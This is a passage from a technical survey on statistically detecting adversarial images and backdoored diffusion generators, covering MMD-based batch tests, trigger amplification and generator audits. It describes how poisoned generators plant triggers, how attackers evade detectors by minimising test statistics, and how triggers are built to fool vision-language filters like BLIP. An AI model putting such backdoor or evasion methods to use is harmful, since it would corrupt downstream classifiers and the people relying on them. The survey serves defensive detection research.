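Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 among clean images and poisoning raises its mean by 0.2. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUC for single images is about 0.56, hardly better than chance. But the mean of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the same shift is two standard deviations for 100 images and four for 400. With a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the defender would detect the shift 64% of the time with 100 images and 99% of the time with 400.

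Averaging a score works only if poisoning shifts most images' scores in the same direction. If it raises some scores and lowers others, the mean may not change. A two-sample test can still detect the difference because it compares the whole distributions of the two sets of images.

### A two-sample test step by step

The defender needs a reference set $X$ of $n$ clean images and a query batch $Y$ of $m$ suspect ones.

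1. Choose a statistic $T(X,Y)$, a number that tends to be larger the more the two sets differ, and compute it.
2. Pool all $n+m$ images, shuffle them, deal them into new sets of $n$ and $m$, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $R$ times to get the values $T_1, \dots, T_R$.
4. Compute the p-value, $p = \dfrac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \geq T(X,Y)\}}{R+1}$.
5. Flag the batch if $p \leq \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is usually 0.05.

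If both sets come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, so the real split is one more random split. Its value is equally likely to take any rank among the $R+1$ values. With 100 shuffles, the test flags a batch when at most four shuffled values reach the real one, which happens to a clean batch at most 5 times in 101. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) use standard results in *USAD* to prove that the false alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$ for any number of shuffles.

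This guarantee doesn't depend on the statistic. The statistic affects only the test's power, which is its true positive rate on batches.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most work on adversarial images uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the statistic. It is the largest gap between the average values that any function from a chosen family takes on the two distributions. A kernel $k(x,y)$, which measures how similar two images are, determines the family and also gives a formula that avoids searching through it:

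$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] .$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent images from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent images from $Q$. The result is large when images resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/b^2}$, which equals 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth $b$ controls how quickly the kernel falls as the distance between images grows.

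In a small example, the reference points are 0, 1 and 2, the query points are 4, 5 and 6, and $b = 1$. Points one apart have a similarity of $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, and points two apart have $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. The average similarity within each set is $(0.368 + 0.368 + 0.018)/3 \approx 0.251$. The average over the nine pairs between the sets is 0.002. The estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is therefore about $0.251 + 0.251 - 2 \times 0.002$, or 0.50.

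One shuffle might give the sets 0, 2, 5 and 1, 4, 6. The average similarity is now 0.006 within each set and 0.166 between them, so the estimate is about $-0.32$. (The true value can't be negative, but the estimate can, because it leaves out each point's similarity to itself.) There are 20 ways to split six points into two sets of three. The original split and the same split with the sets swapped tie for the highest value, so the p-value is $2/20 = 0.1$. With three points in each set, the p-value can never be below 0.05, even when the sets don't overlap. With four points in each set, there are 70 possible splits, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

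With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can therefore detect any difference in principle, but it may need far more images than a defender has.

### From raw pixels to classifier features

Detecting adversarial images with statistical tests on batches goes back to Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would classify them correctly. They applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel directly to the pixels, and counted an attack as detected only if the test flagged all 200 batches they tried.

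On MNIST, detection took 10 images for an attack on a linear classifier, 50 for the sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues with $\epsilon = 0.275$, and 100 for JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels per digit. An attack on a decision tree changed about one pixel per digit, and even 500 images weren't enough to detect it. Detection may be harder on photographs, because some of these perturbations are large enough to see and almost any perturbation turns part of MNIST's black background grey.

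Grosse and colleagues also measured how much harmless changes affect MMD. Between training digits and ordinary test digits, it was 0.105. The sign attack raised it to 0.603. Mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306, and blurring them raised it to 1.021, which was higher than for any of the attacks. A large MMD therefore shows that the images have changed, but not that anyone meant to fool a classifier.

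Running the test on one class at a time can reduce the number of images required. For JSMA on MNIST, the researchers needed only 50 digits when they grouped them by original class, but still needed 100 when they grouped them by the classifier's wrong answer. (In their discussion, they claim that the second grouping works better, which contradicts these figures.) For a generator, the requested label corresponds to the original class, so a defender who has that label can use the first grouping.

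Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can evade their approach by searching more carefully for a small perturbation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10 and found that it failed against six attacks. They attributed the failure to how researchers had used MMD rather than to MMD itself, and made three changes.

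The original kernel compared raw pixels, where a perturbation is small next to the ordinary differences between photographs. Their version, SAMMD, compares the features $\phi(x)$ from the classifier's second-to-last layer as well:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \epsilon_0\big]\, q(x,y) .$$

Both $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels, with $\kappa$ applied to features and $q$ to the images themselves. The small constant $\epsilon_0$ keeps some of the pixel comparison, so the true MMD is still zero only when the distributions are identical.

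Second, SAMMD tunes $\epsilon_0$ and the two bandwidths instead of fixing them in advance. It uses part of each set to find the values that make the estimated $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ largest relative to its standard deviation, which roughly maximises the test's power. It then runs the test on the remaining images, because tuning and testing on the same images would make a clean batch look different by chance.

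The third change accounts for images that aren't independent of one another. An attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph, or attack the images on which the classifier trained. Gao and colleagues found that a standard measure of dependence was 1% to 14% higher in such sets than in clean ones. Ordinary shuffling then sets the threshold too low, and an MMD test on these sets had a false alarm rate above the intended 5%. SAMMD replaces the shuffles with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights that are similar for neighbouring images and so preserves some of the dependence. A defender who generates every picture from fresh starting noise doesn't have this problem, because the pictures are independent draws from the same generator, but it could affect a moderator whose batch contains many variations on one picture.

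With 500 images perturbed by up to 8/255, SAMMD had higher power than the other tests compared for all six attacks. It also worked when the features came from a ResNet-34 and the images were made to fool a ResNet-18, or the reverse. This is encouraging for a defender who doesn't have access to the target classifier, although the two networks have closely related designs.

Gao and colleagues also tried MMD on features derived from local intrinsic dimensionality and from Mahalanobis distance. Both versions flagged far more than 5% of clean batches, so the researchers discarded them. They attribute the false alarms to the features' sensitivity to any disturbance.

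### Spread and response to noise

SAMMD needs fairly large batches. Zhou and colleagues found that MMD on classifier features flagged 91% of fully adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD misses batches because it mainly detects shifts in the centre of the feature distribution, whereas attacks often change its spread. They proposed two statistics to detect changes in spread.

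Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how spread out the two sets are in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel $\ell$ on the features $f(x)$, the spread of a distribution $P$ is

$$V_P = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),f(x'))], \qquad \mathrm{VD} = (V_P - V_Q)^2 .$$

The spread is close to 0 if all the images have similar features and close to 1 if they have little in common. VD relies on an attack pushing images away from where clean images lie and changing their spread in the process. It can't detect a shift that leaves the spread unchanged. In the toy example, both sets have a spread of $1 - 0.251 = 0.749$, so VD is zero even though the sets don't overlap.

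Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how an image's features respond to noise. The program makes 200 copies of each image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, and records the features of every copy. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ describes how much the features vary and in which directions. PCD is the squared MMD between the matrices from the two sets. The method is based on the assumption that adversarial images lie near a decision boundary and are therefore less stable under noise. The test would also respond to unusually stable images, which matters for poisoned generators because their images could lie well past the boundary.

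Zhou and colleagues checked both assumptions on an artificial two-dimensional classifier. Widening the spread of the points raised VD but not PCD, while moving them towards the boundary raised PCD but not VD. Among four real attacks limited to 1/255, VD and PCD both had the most power against the same attack, which changed the spread most and produced the images closest to the boundary.

USAD combines VD and PCD into the statistic $t^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} t$, where $t$ is the vector $(\mathrm{VD}, \mathrm{PCD})$ and $\hat\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix across batches of clean images. This gives less weight to a component that varies a lot among clean batches and avoids counting the same evidence twice. The program estimates $\hat\Sigma$ before the test and keeps it fixed during the shuffles.

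The next table shows power at a 5% false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 4/255 with projected gradient descent. Every image in the query batches is adversarial. In the detector-aware columns, the attacker also tried to minimise the statistic in that row. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines several kernels.

| Test | 10 images | 50 images | 10 images, detector-aware | 50 images, detector-aware |
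|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 83.2% | not given | not given |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 100% | not given | not given |
| PCD | 48.6% | 100% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

USAD needs only ten images here, but weaker perturbations are harder. For AutoAttack at 1/255, its power was 29.8% with 50 images.

VD is the best single statistic against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but the worst against one who does. An attacker can apparently restore the normal spread easily, while hiding the response to noise is harder. In another test, the attacker used 200 steps per image to make Carlini-Wagner perturbations designed to be as small as possible and to evade detection. USAD then flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 images. PFD, which judges images one at a time, detected none of the images from the same kind of attack. Measured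 by L2 size, these perturbations were less than a tenth as large as the 4/255 limit allows, so they may be hard to detect even without the evasion. Zhou and colleagues don't report a version without it, so the effect of evasion can't be separated from the effect of small perturbations.

Gao and colleagues argued that SAMMD should be difficult to evade because it tunes its kernel on part of the batch under test, so an attacker can't know the final kernel in advance. They instead attacked a version with fixed settings. When they designed the attack both to fool the classifier and to lower the test statistic, only 61.34% of the images still fooled the classifier, and SAMMD continued to detect them.

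### How mixing dilutes the evidence

A lightly poisoned generator produces mostly harmless pictures. If a share $\eta$ of the query images comes from an adversarial distribution $A$ and the rest from the clean distribution $P$, the clean parts cancel in the comparison, leaving

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q_\eta) = \eta^2\, \mathrm{MMD}^2(P, A) .$$

When 20% of the images in a batch are adversarial, the squared discrepancy is only 4% of its value for a fully adversarial batch. The following results are for batches of 50, again with perturbations of up to 4/255.

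| Adversarial share | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34.4% | 35.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 19.6% | 14.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

At a share of 20%, SAMMD flags batches about as often as it flags clean ones. VD does much better, perhaps because mixing two groups with different centres creates spread of its own. Zhou and colleagues derive the spread of the mixture:

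$$V_{Q_\eta} = (1-\eta)V_P + \eta V_A + \eta(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A) .$$

In the toy example, VD is zero for a batch containing only 4, 5 and 6, but not for a batch that mixes those points with clean ones. The terms can also cancel if the adversarial images are more tightly clustered than the clean ones by the right amount, in which case the mixture has a normal spread and VD does not detect it. USAD does worse than VD alone in this table because it also gives weight to PCD, which contributes little when adversarial images make up a small share of the batch.

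The test's reliability depends on the effective sample size $N = nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ is the number of reference images and $m$ is the number of query images. Zhou and colleagues show that, up to constants, the test is reliable when $N\eta^2\Delta^2$ is large enough. Here $\eta$ is the share of query images that are adversarial, and $\Delta$ measures how far the adversarial distribution differs from the clean one in the property being tested. Halving the adversarial share therefore requires about four times the effective size. Collecting more query images isn't enough if the reference set stays small, because $N$ cannot exceed $n$. With 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 query images raises $N$ only from 33 to 91. The USAD results with 100 reference images and stronger perturbations of up to 8/255 reflect this limit.

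| Adversarial share | 50 query images | 200 query images | 1,000 query images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 4.4% (no adversarial images) | 6.1% | 6.7% |

By the formula, matching the 65% in the first row at a share of 5% requires an effective size of about 133. A set of 100 reference images can't provide that, but roughly 267 images in each set would. Someone who can run both a clean and a suspect generator can easily draw that many, so small shares are less of an obstacle for them than for most defenders.

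Batch tests are less useful to a moderator when few uploads are adversarial. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are adversarial and the moderator tests them in batches of 50, each batch contains 0.5 adversarial images on average. Across the 200 batches, the test would raise about ten false alarms and hardly any true ones. Grouping uploads by account would help if one account posts many of the adversarial images.

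A flagged batch also doesn't show which images triggered the flag. Zhou and colleagues split VD and PCD into contributions from single images, which a defender could use to decide which images to inspect first. But the test controls the false alarm rate only for the batch as a whole.

### Harmless differences

These tests check whether two distributions are equal, so harmless differences can also trigger them. Zhou and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. With batches of 50 and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, PCD flagged 7.8% of the harmless batches and VD flagged 9.8%. Both flagged every batch perturbed by up to 4/255.

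Zhou and colleagues then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged. PCD still detected 99.6% of the adversarial batches and VD 99.9%. This suggests testing whether two distributions are *close enough* rather than equal, with the tolerance set from differences known to be harmless. They leave a formal version of such a test to future work. Their result also comes from comparing a mild harmless shift with fully adversarial batches. If only a tenth of the images were adversarial, the two kinds of shift could be much closer in size.

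Larger batches don't solve the problem, because the theorems that imply USAD will eventually detect a small poisoned share also imply that it will eventually detect a small harmless difference, as long as that difference affects VD or PCD. A defender who collects thousands of images to find 2% poisoning must therefore match the two sources much more carefully than one who tests 50 images.

### Choosing a reference for a generator

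As with the single-image scores, a test that compares generated images with photographs, or generated digits with MNIST, is likely to flag both clean and poisoned generators once the batches are large enough.

The reference set should contain outputs of a clean generator for the same prompts, in the same proportions. If a tenth of the suspect pictures show golf balls but a third of the reference pictures do, the two sets' features will differ for that reason alone. The number of denoising steps, the image size and the file format should also match.

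Testing each prompt separately prevents some of the dilution. CRAFTed-Diffusion targets one class, so in a batch divided evenly among ten classes, at most about a tenth of the pictures would show the effect. In the attack's most successful case, a batch of only tench pictures would be almost entirely adversarial. But ten independent tests at a 5% false alarm rate have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Using $\alpha = 0.005$ for each test keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 199 shuffles, because the lowest p-value that 100 shuffles can give is about 0.01.

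Testing for equality is appropriate only if an honest supplier's generator would match the reference exactly. This holds when the supplier claims to offer an unaltered copy of a public model, but anyone who has the file can compare it directly with the original. The test is more useful when a service claims to run a known model but provides only the pictures. Many downloaded generators are openly fine-tuned versions of a public model, so their pictures will differ from the original's even if nobody has poisoned them.

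The digit generators raise a similar difficulty, since two clean ones trained from different random starting weights may also produce slightly different distributions. A defender could train 20 clean generators, use one as the reference, and measure how far the other 19 and the suspect differ from it. If the suspect differs most, its p-value is $1/20$, by the same ranking argument as before but applied to generators instead of images. Training this many generators is practical for MNIST but not for a model the size of Stable Diffusion, where the defender would have to use whatever harmless fine-tuned versions are available.

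None of these three papers tested generated images, so the power of USAD and SAMMD against a poisoned generator is unknown. Judging by their misreading rates, the digit generators seem to produce a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures, to which the formulas for mixing would apply. Altering the weights of Stable Diffusion could instead shift every picture slightly. There would then be no clean pictures to dilute the batch, and the batch size needed would depend on the size of the shift. A defender who has the target classifier and the requested labels can also count misreadings, which may need fewer images than either test.

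## Generators whose images carry a repeated trigger pattern

Some poisoned generators add a repeated pattern to their images of one class. A classifier trained on these images learns to associate the pattern with that class, so anyone who later adds the pattern to a different image can make the classifier choose that class. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. The generated images look normal, match their labels and need not fool any existing classifier. A backdoor attack whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels is called a clean-label attack.

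These images threaten the same user, who downloads a generator to make training images, though they are not adversarial images as defined earlier. They may also be easier to detect, because the classifier can learn the trigger only if it looks much the same from image to image, and the signal from a repeated pattern can add up over a batch.

### What an average picture reveals

Suppose a defender has $n$ pictures of one class, and a share $\eta$ of them contains a pattern $\delta$ on top of the ordinary picture $u_i$. The average picture is

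$$\bar x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i + \eta\,\delta .$$

As with averaged scores, a pixel's random variation shrinks from a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, but the pattern's contribution stays the same. For the pattern to exceed the variation by a factor of $k$ at a pixel that it changes by $d$, the defender needs

$$n \geq \left(\frac{k\,\sigma}{\eta\, d}\right)^2 .$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, a change of 0.1 and $k = 3$, detection requires 57 pictures if all of them carry the pattern and 5,625 if a tenth do. Combining evidence from many pixels lowers these numbers.

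When images are averaged, perturbations that point in unrelated directions cancel out at the same rate as the ordinary variation, so a larger batch doesn't help reveal them. The poisoned digits are probably an intermediate case, because similar digits should receive somewhat similar perturbations. Comparing the average of a few thousand generated 3s with the average from a clean generator would easily test this.

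The average also needs a reference for comparison, because averaging preserves the ripples that any generator leaves in its images as well as the trigger. If the trigger appears in only one class, the generator's other classes can partly serve as the reference, since they share the ripples but not the trigger. Their content differs, though, so a sharp-edged square or regular stripes would be easier to recognise as a trigger than a soft patch of colour.

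### How often the trigger appears

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured how often a generator reproduces a trigger. Most of their experiments used wrong labels. In one, they stamped a trigger on 10% of the Imagenette pictures that didn't show garbage trucks and relabelled these as garbage trucks. They left the pictures of real garbage trucks unstamped and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the whole set.

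They then asked the generator for 1,000 images of garbage trucks. In 54% of the images, it drew something else and included the trigger. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the trigger, a combination that did not occur in the training data. Almost all the rest were normal. To count the triggers, they used a classifier trained to recognise that trigger, which a defender wouldn't have.

In total, 73.4% of the pictures carried the trigger, and Pan and colleagues call the increase over the training data trigger amplification. Comparing 73.4% with the poisoning rate of 10% would exaggerate it, because all the stamped pictures had the same label. If $p$ is the stamped share of the other classes, $N_t$ the number of real target-class pictures and $N_{nt}$ the number of other pictures, the trigger's share among training pictures with the target label is

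$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt} + N_t} .$$

For ten classes of roughly equal size and $p = 10\%$, this is about 47%. The next table shows the same comparison for other runs, including some on Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 pictures each.

| Dataset | Share of other classes stamped | Trigger share under the target label, training | Trigger share in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
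| Imagenette | 5% | about 31% | 50.2% |
| Imagenette | 10% | about 47% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | about 41% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | about 58% | 94.0% |

The effect is smaller than the poisoning rates suggest, but it still helps a defender who averages pictures, because the number of pictures needed falls with the square of the share that carry the trigger. Raising that share from 41% to 90% cuts the number needed by a factor of nearly five. Pan and colleagues also found more amplification at higher guidance weights, which make the generator follow the prompt more closely. A defender who controls the generator could raise the guidance weight when generating test pictures.

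At a low poisoning rate, a defender might find the trigger in generated pictures that do little harm to a classifier trained on them. When Pan and colleagues stamped the trigger on only 1% of the images in the other classes, most generated pictures with the trigger showed the correct object. The trigger worked in 87.1% of tests on a classifier trained on the original poisoned set, but in only 0.65% of tests on one trained on the generated pictures. At 5%, these rates were 99.4% and 55.6%.

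Pan and colleagues also ran a clean-label test, which combined a trigger with adversarial perturbations. The generator again reproduced the trigger more often than it had appeared in training. A separately trained classifier assigned all the generated images to the requested classes, so any perturbations that survived were not enough to fool it. The perturbations may have been made for a different classifier. Even so, the result suggests that a generator can learn a repeated pattern from images whose perturbations have no visible effect on its output.

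### Rare triggers and triggers that depend on the prompt

The attacker can also make the trigger rare. In the clean-label version of TEMPO-Diffusion by Aiken and colleagues, between 8.8% and 13.3% of the pictures of the affected class carried the trigger, and none of the pictures of other classes did. On CIFAR-10, the trigger fooled classifiers trained on these pictures in 96.5% of tests when the generator used ordinary sampling, and in 49.2% when it used the faster DDIM method. The attack was weaker on two sets of traffic signs, succeeding in 28.4% and 64.4% of tests with ordinary sampling and in 17.6% and 28.6% with DDIM.

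The trigger was an 8 × 8 pixel magenta square, which Aiken and colleagues chose because it was easy to count. They note that a real attacker could use something subtler. If the square lowers a pixel's green value by half the brightness range and appears in a tenth of the pictures, the defender needs 225 pictures by the formula above. In other experiments, the square could appear in any of nine places. Each place would get a ninth of the squares, so the defender would need 81 times as many pictures.

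Two existing detectors, UFID and Diff-Cleanse, look for outputs that are unusually similar to one another. Aiken and colleagues didn't test them, reasoning that TEMPO-Diffusion puts the square into many different pictures. That is a good argument against comparing whole pictures, but a square in a fixed place would still show up in the average of the outputs. The only defence they tested searches the generator for an input trigger.

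The attack in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) is harder to find by sampling. The altered Stable Diffusion adds the pattern only when the prompt contains certain words, such as common misspellings of a class name, so a defender who generates test pictures with correctly spelled prompts may never see it. The attack needs few such prompts. With 10,000 generated pictures for CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on the classifier in 50.3% of tests when the words appeared in 0.5% of prompts, and in 94.2% when they appeared in 2%. If these percentages are of all prompts, 0.5% is about 50 pictures, which would all have the same label and make up around 5% of that class.

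The user files a picture of one class, such as a dog, under another, such as cat, so this is not a clean-label attack. A person who looked at the picture would notice the wrong label, but an automatic check might not, because Al Nahian and colleagues designed the trigger pattern to mislead vision-language models as well. When they asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the labelled object was present, it accepted 97.2% of the pictures with the designed trigger and only 0.5% of those with an ordinary, fixed trigger. Filtering with BLIP cut the attack's success rate to 3.4% with the ordinary trigger, but the rate with the designed trigger was still 99.8%. By the definition used so far, these pictures are adversarial images for BLIP and backdoor training data for the classifier trained on them.

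Al Nahian and colleagues also tested ZIP, a defence that cleans each picture with a diffusion model before it reaches an infected classifier. ZIP cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 18.7%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 85.6% to 52.6%, which makes it impractical here.

### Fine patterns get lost

All these calculations assume that the generator reproduces the trigger faithfully. *Data-Chain Backdoor* tested this assumption with four clean-label triggers. It trained CIFAR-10 generators from scratch after adding a trigger to all or half of the pictures in one class, then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The table shows how often the trigger made these classifiers predict the target class, compared with classifiers trained directly on poisoned real pictures.

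| Trigger | All stamped: real pictures | All stamped: via generator | Half stamped: real pictures | Half stamped: via generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |

SIG (faint stripes) and LC are simple patterns, and they lost no effectiveness when the attacker stamped the whole class. COMBAT and Narcissus depend on finer detail and lost more than 20 percentage points. The headline range of about 60% to nearly 100% applies only when the whole class is stamped, since LC fell to 14.1% with half the class stamped.

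*Data-Chain Backdoor* attributes the larger losses at half to less consistent reproduction of the trigger. This is hard to reconcile with the amplification that Pan and colleagues observed, but the setups differ. Pan and colleagues mostly used a guidance weight of 5, while *Data-Chain Backdoor* used 1.8. It also inferred the inconsistency from the classifiers rather than from a count of the triggers.

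Plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on pictures with the COMBAT trigger worked much worse, with a success rate of 2.5%. The classifier's ordinary mistakes could explain most of that. It was right on 84.3% of clean pictures, and if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would choose each wrong class 1.7% of the time.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* gives three reasons why fine triggers can be lost. A generator that has already learned from a huge collection of pictures is hard to teach new fine patterns. Stable Diffusion's compression step blurs or removes small pixel changes. Denoising tends to produce smooth results, so it treats what remains of a fine trigger as noise and weakens it at each step. The CIFAR-10 generator works directly on pixels, so denoising could explain the losses of COMBAT and Narcissus there, but compression can't.

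However, the 2.5% does not measure the effect of smoothing alone. The run also produced poor images, with an FID of 79.2 compared with 23.1 for a model fine-tuned on clean data, and the researchers report that the trigger had leaked into the other classes. A pattern that appears in every class does not help a classifier distinguish between them, so the attack can fail even if the generator reproduces the trigger. The leak would also make the other classes a poor reference for an average. The attack reached 46.5% after the researchers modified it, so using a pre-trained generator does not protect against it.

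Smoothing blurs the trigger, so a defender who searches pixels for an exact copy of a known trigger may miss it. The defender would do better to pass the trigger through the generator's autoencoder first and search for the result. The detail that survives smoothing is likely to be coarse, and ordinary picture content also varies most at coarse scales, which raises $\sigma$ in the formula and therefore the number of pictures needed. Regular stripes are an exception because they concentrate their power at a single frequency, where the Fourier transform of the average picture should show a peak.

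General measures of picture quality are of little use for detecting these generators. On CIFAR-10, the fully stamped generators had FIDs between 8.99 and 9.47, compared with 9.03 for the clean one. Two defences that inspect the finished classifier also did not help against the fine-tuned attack. Fine-Pruning removes the parts of the network that clean pictures hardly activate, but no amount of pruning stopped the attack while keeping accuracy high. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small pattern that pushes pictures into one class, but it did not flag the infected classifiers.

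### Groups in feature space

A trigger that is hard to see in the pixels may be obvious in the features of a classifier that has learned to rely on it. If the trigger moves a picture's features by $\Delta$ on average and leaves their spread unchanged, the covariance matrix of the whole class becomes

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_P + \eta(1-\eta)\,\Delta\Delta^\top ,$$

where $\Sigma_P$ is the covariance among clean pictures. The pictures now vary more along the direction of $\Delta$. Spectral analysis finds the direction $v$ in which the features $\phi(x)$ vary most around their mean $\mu$, and gives each picture the score

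$$s(x) = \big(v^\top(\phi(x)-\mu)\big)^2 .$$

The pictures with the highest scores are suspect. Tran, Li and Madry proposed this method for poisoned training sets in 2018. Clustering relies on the same gap, but splits the class into two groups and measures the distance between them.

Both methods depend heavily on $\eta$. If clean features have a variance of at most $\lambda$ in any direction, the trigger's direction stands out roughly when $\eta(1-\eta)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. This requires a shift of about 2 standard deviations when half the images carry the trigger, 3.3 when 10% do, and 14 when 0.5% do.

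If all the pictures carry the trigger, the extra term is zero. Clustering and spectral analysis within the class both fail because there is no clean group to separate them from. This is the fully stamped case in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, and averaging works best here. Amplification can also mislead clustering. If 73.4% of the pictures carry the trigger, as Pan and colleagues observed, a defender who assumes that the smaller group is poisoned would discard the clean pictures and keep the poisoned ones.

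The choice of classifier also matters, because a public network that was not trained on images with the trigger may barely respond to it. The user of a downloaded generator could train a trial classifier on the generated pictures and examine its features before using the pictures for anything else. If the trial classifier learns the backdoor, the trigger should strongly affect its features.

None of these three methods appears in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, Aiken and colleagues, or *Data-Chain Backdoor*. The closest measurements come from three other detectors that Pan and colleagues applied to both training and generated pictures. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the classifier's answer, and that part is small if a trigger determines the answer. STRIP blends the picture with others and checks whether the answer stays the same. FCT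 measures how much the features change when the picture is transformed. The table shows AUCs for a faint cartoon pattern at a 5% poisoning rate, first for training pictures and then for generated ones.

| Detector | Imagenette | Caltech15 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.561 → 0.766 | 0.612 → 0.682 | 0.820 → 0.961 |
| STRIP | 0.873 → 0.990 | 0.800 → 0.828 | 0.925 → 0.926 |
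| FCT | 0.692 → 0.797 | 0.760 → 0.833 | 0.854 → 0.861 |

The detection AUC rose in all 54 of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.252. They credit amplification, but a larger share of images with the trigger can't raise the AUC by itself, because the AUC depends only on how well the scores separate the two groups. Perhaps the generator draws the trigger more clearly than it appeared in training, or perhaps the classifier had memorised many pictures in the poisoned set it trained on and gave less informative scores on them. Scoring new photographs stamped with the trigger would help distinguish these explanations. A user who has only the generator, and not the poisoned set, would have to train the classifier on generated pictures.

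Shared patterns can be harmless. Photographs of tench often show an angler holding the fish, so clustering might split that class into pictures with and without a person. Some generators add an invisible watermark to every image, which would survive averaging as a trigger does. The watermark should appear in every class, which distinguishes it from a trigger tied to one class. The anglers can't be ruled out this way because they are specific to tench, so the defender has to look at the two groups or check whether a clean generator's pictures split the same way.

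## Comparing a suspect generator with a clean one

A defender who can run a clean generator can request the same pictures from it and the suspect one, then measure how the outputs differ. Both poisoning experiments included this kind of comparison, so their published figures give some idea of how well such an audit would work.

### Counting misreadings by requested label

The simplest audit requests $n$ pictures of a class from each generator and counts how many the classifier labels correctly. If the shares are $\hat p_0$ for the clean generator and $\hat p_1$ for the suspect, the usual test statistic is

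$$z = \frac{\hat p_0 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares. If the classifier is equally accurate on both generators' pictures, $z$ exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time.

Beerens and Higham used 100 pictures per class. At that sample size, the drop in accuracy on golf balls from 0.97 to 0.81 gives a $z$ of about 3.6, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 5,000 audits. For French horns, the drop from 1.00 to 0.98 gives a $z$ of only about 1.4, so the audit would miss the attack.

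In eight of the ten attacks, $z$ for the attacked class is above 1.64. But an auditor doesn't know which class to suspect and has to test all ten. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the auditor has to raise the threshold to 2.58, and only tench, springers, golf balls and gas pumps exceed it. Reliably detecting the fall on parachutes, from 0.69 to 0.63, would take about 2,200 parachute images from each generator.

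The audit can also point to the wrong class. For the generator that targets chain saws, $z$ is 1.7 for chain saws but 1.9 for cassette players, whose images the classifier often misclassifies even when they come from the untouched generator.

These calculations treat the two sets of pictures as independent. In fact, Beerens and Higham started both generators from the same noise, so each picture has a counterpart. A paired test ignores the pairs in which the classifier is right about both pictures or wrong about both. It counts the $b$ pairs in which only the clean generator's picture gets the right label and the $c$ pairs in which only the suspect's does, and computes

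$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} .$$

For golf balls, $b-c$ is 16. The published accuracies don't give $b$ and $c$ separately, but the classifier misread only three of the clean golf balls, so $c$ is at most 3 and $z$ lies between 3.4 and 4.0. For parachutes, $z$ could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.4. Pictures from the same noise look almost identical, so most should keep their labels, which would put $z$ towards the upper end. Pairing doesn't help with French horns, where only two labels changed, because two changes in the same direction happen by chance a quarter of the time.

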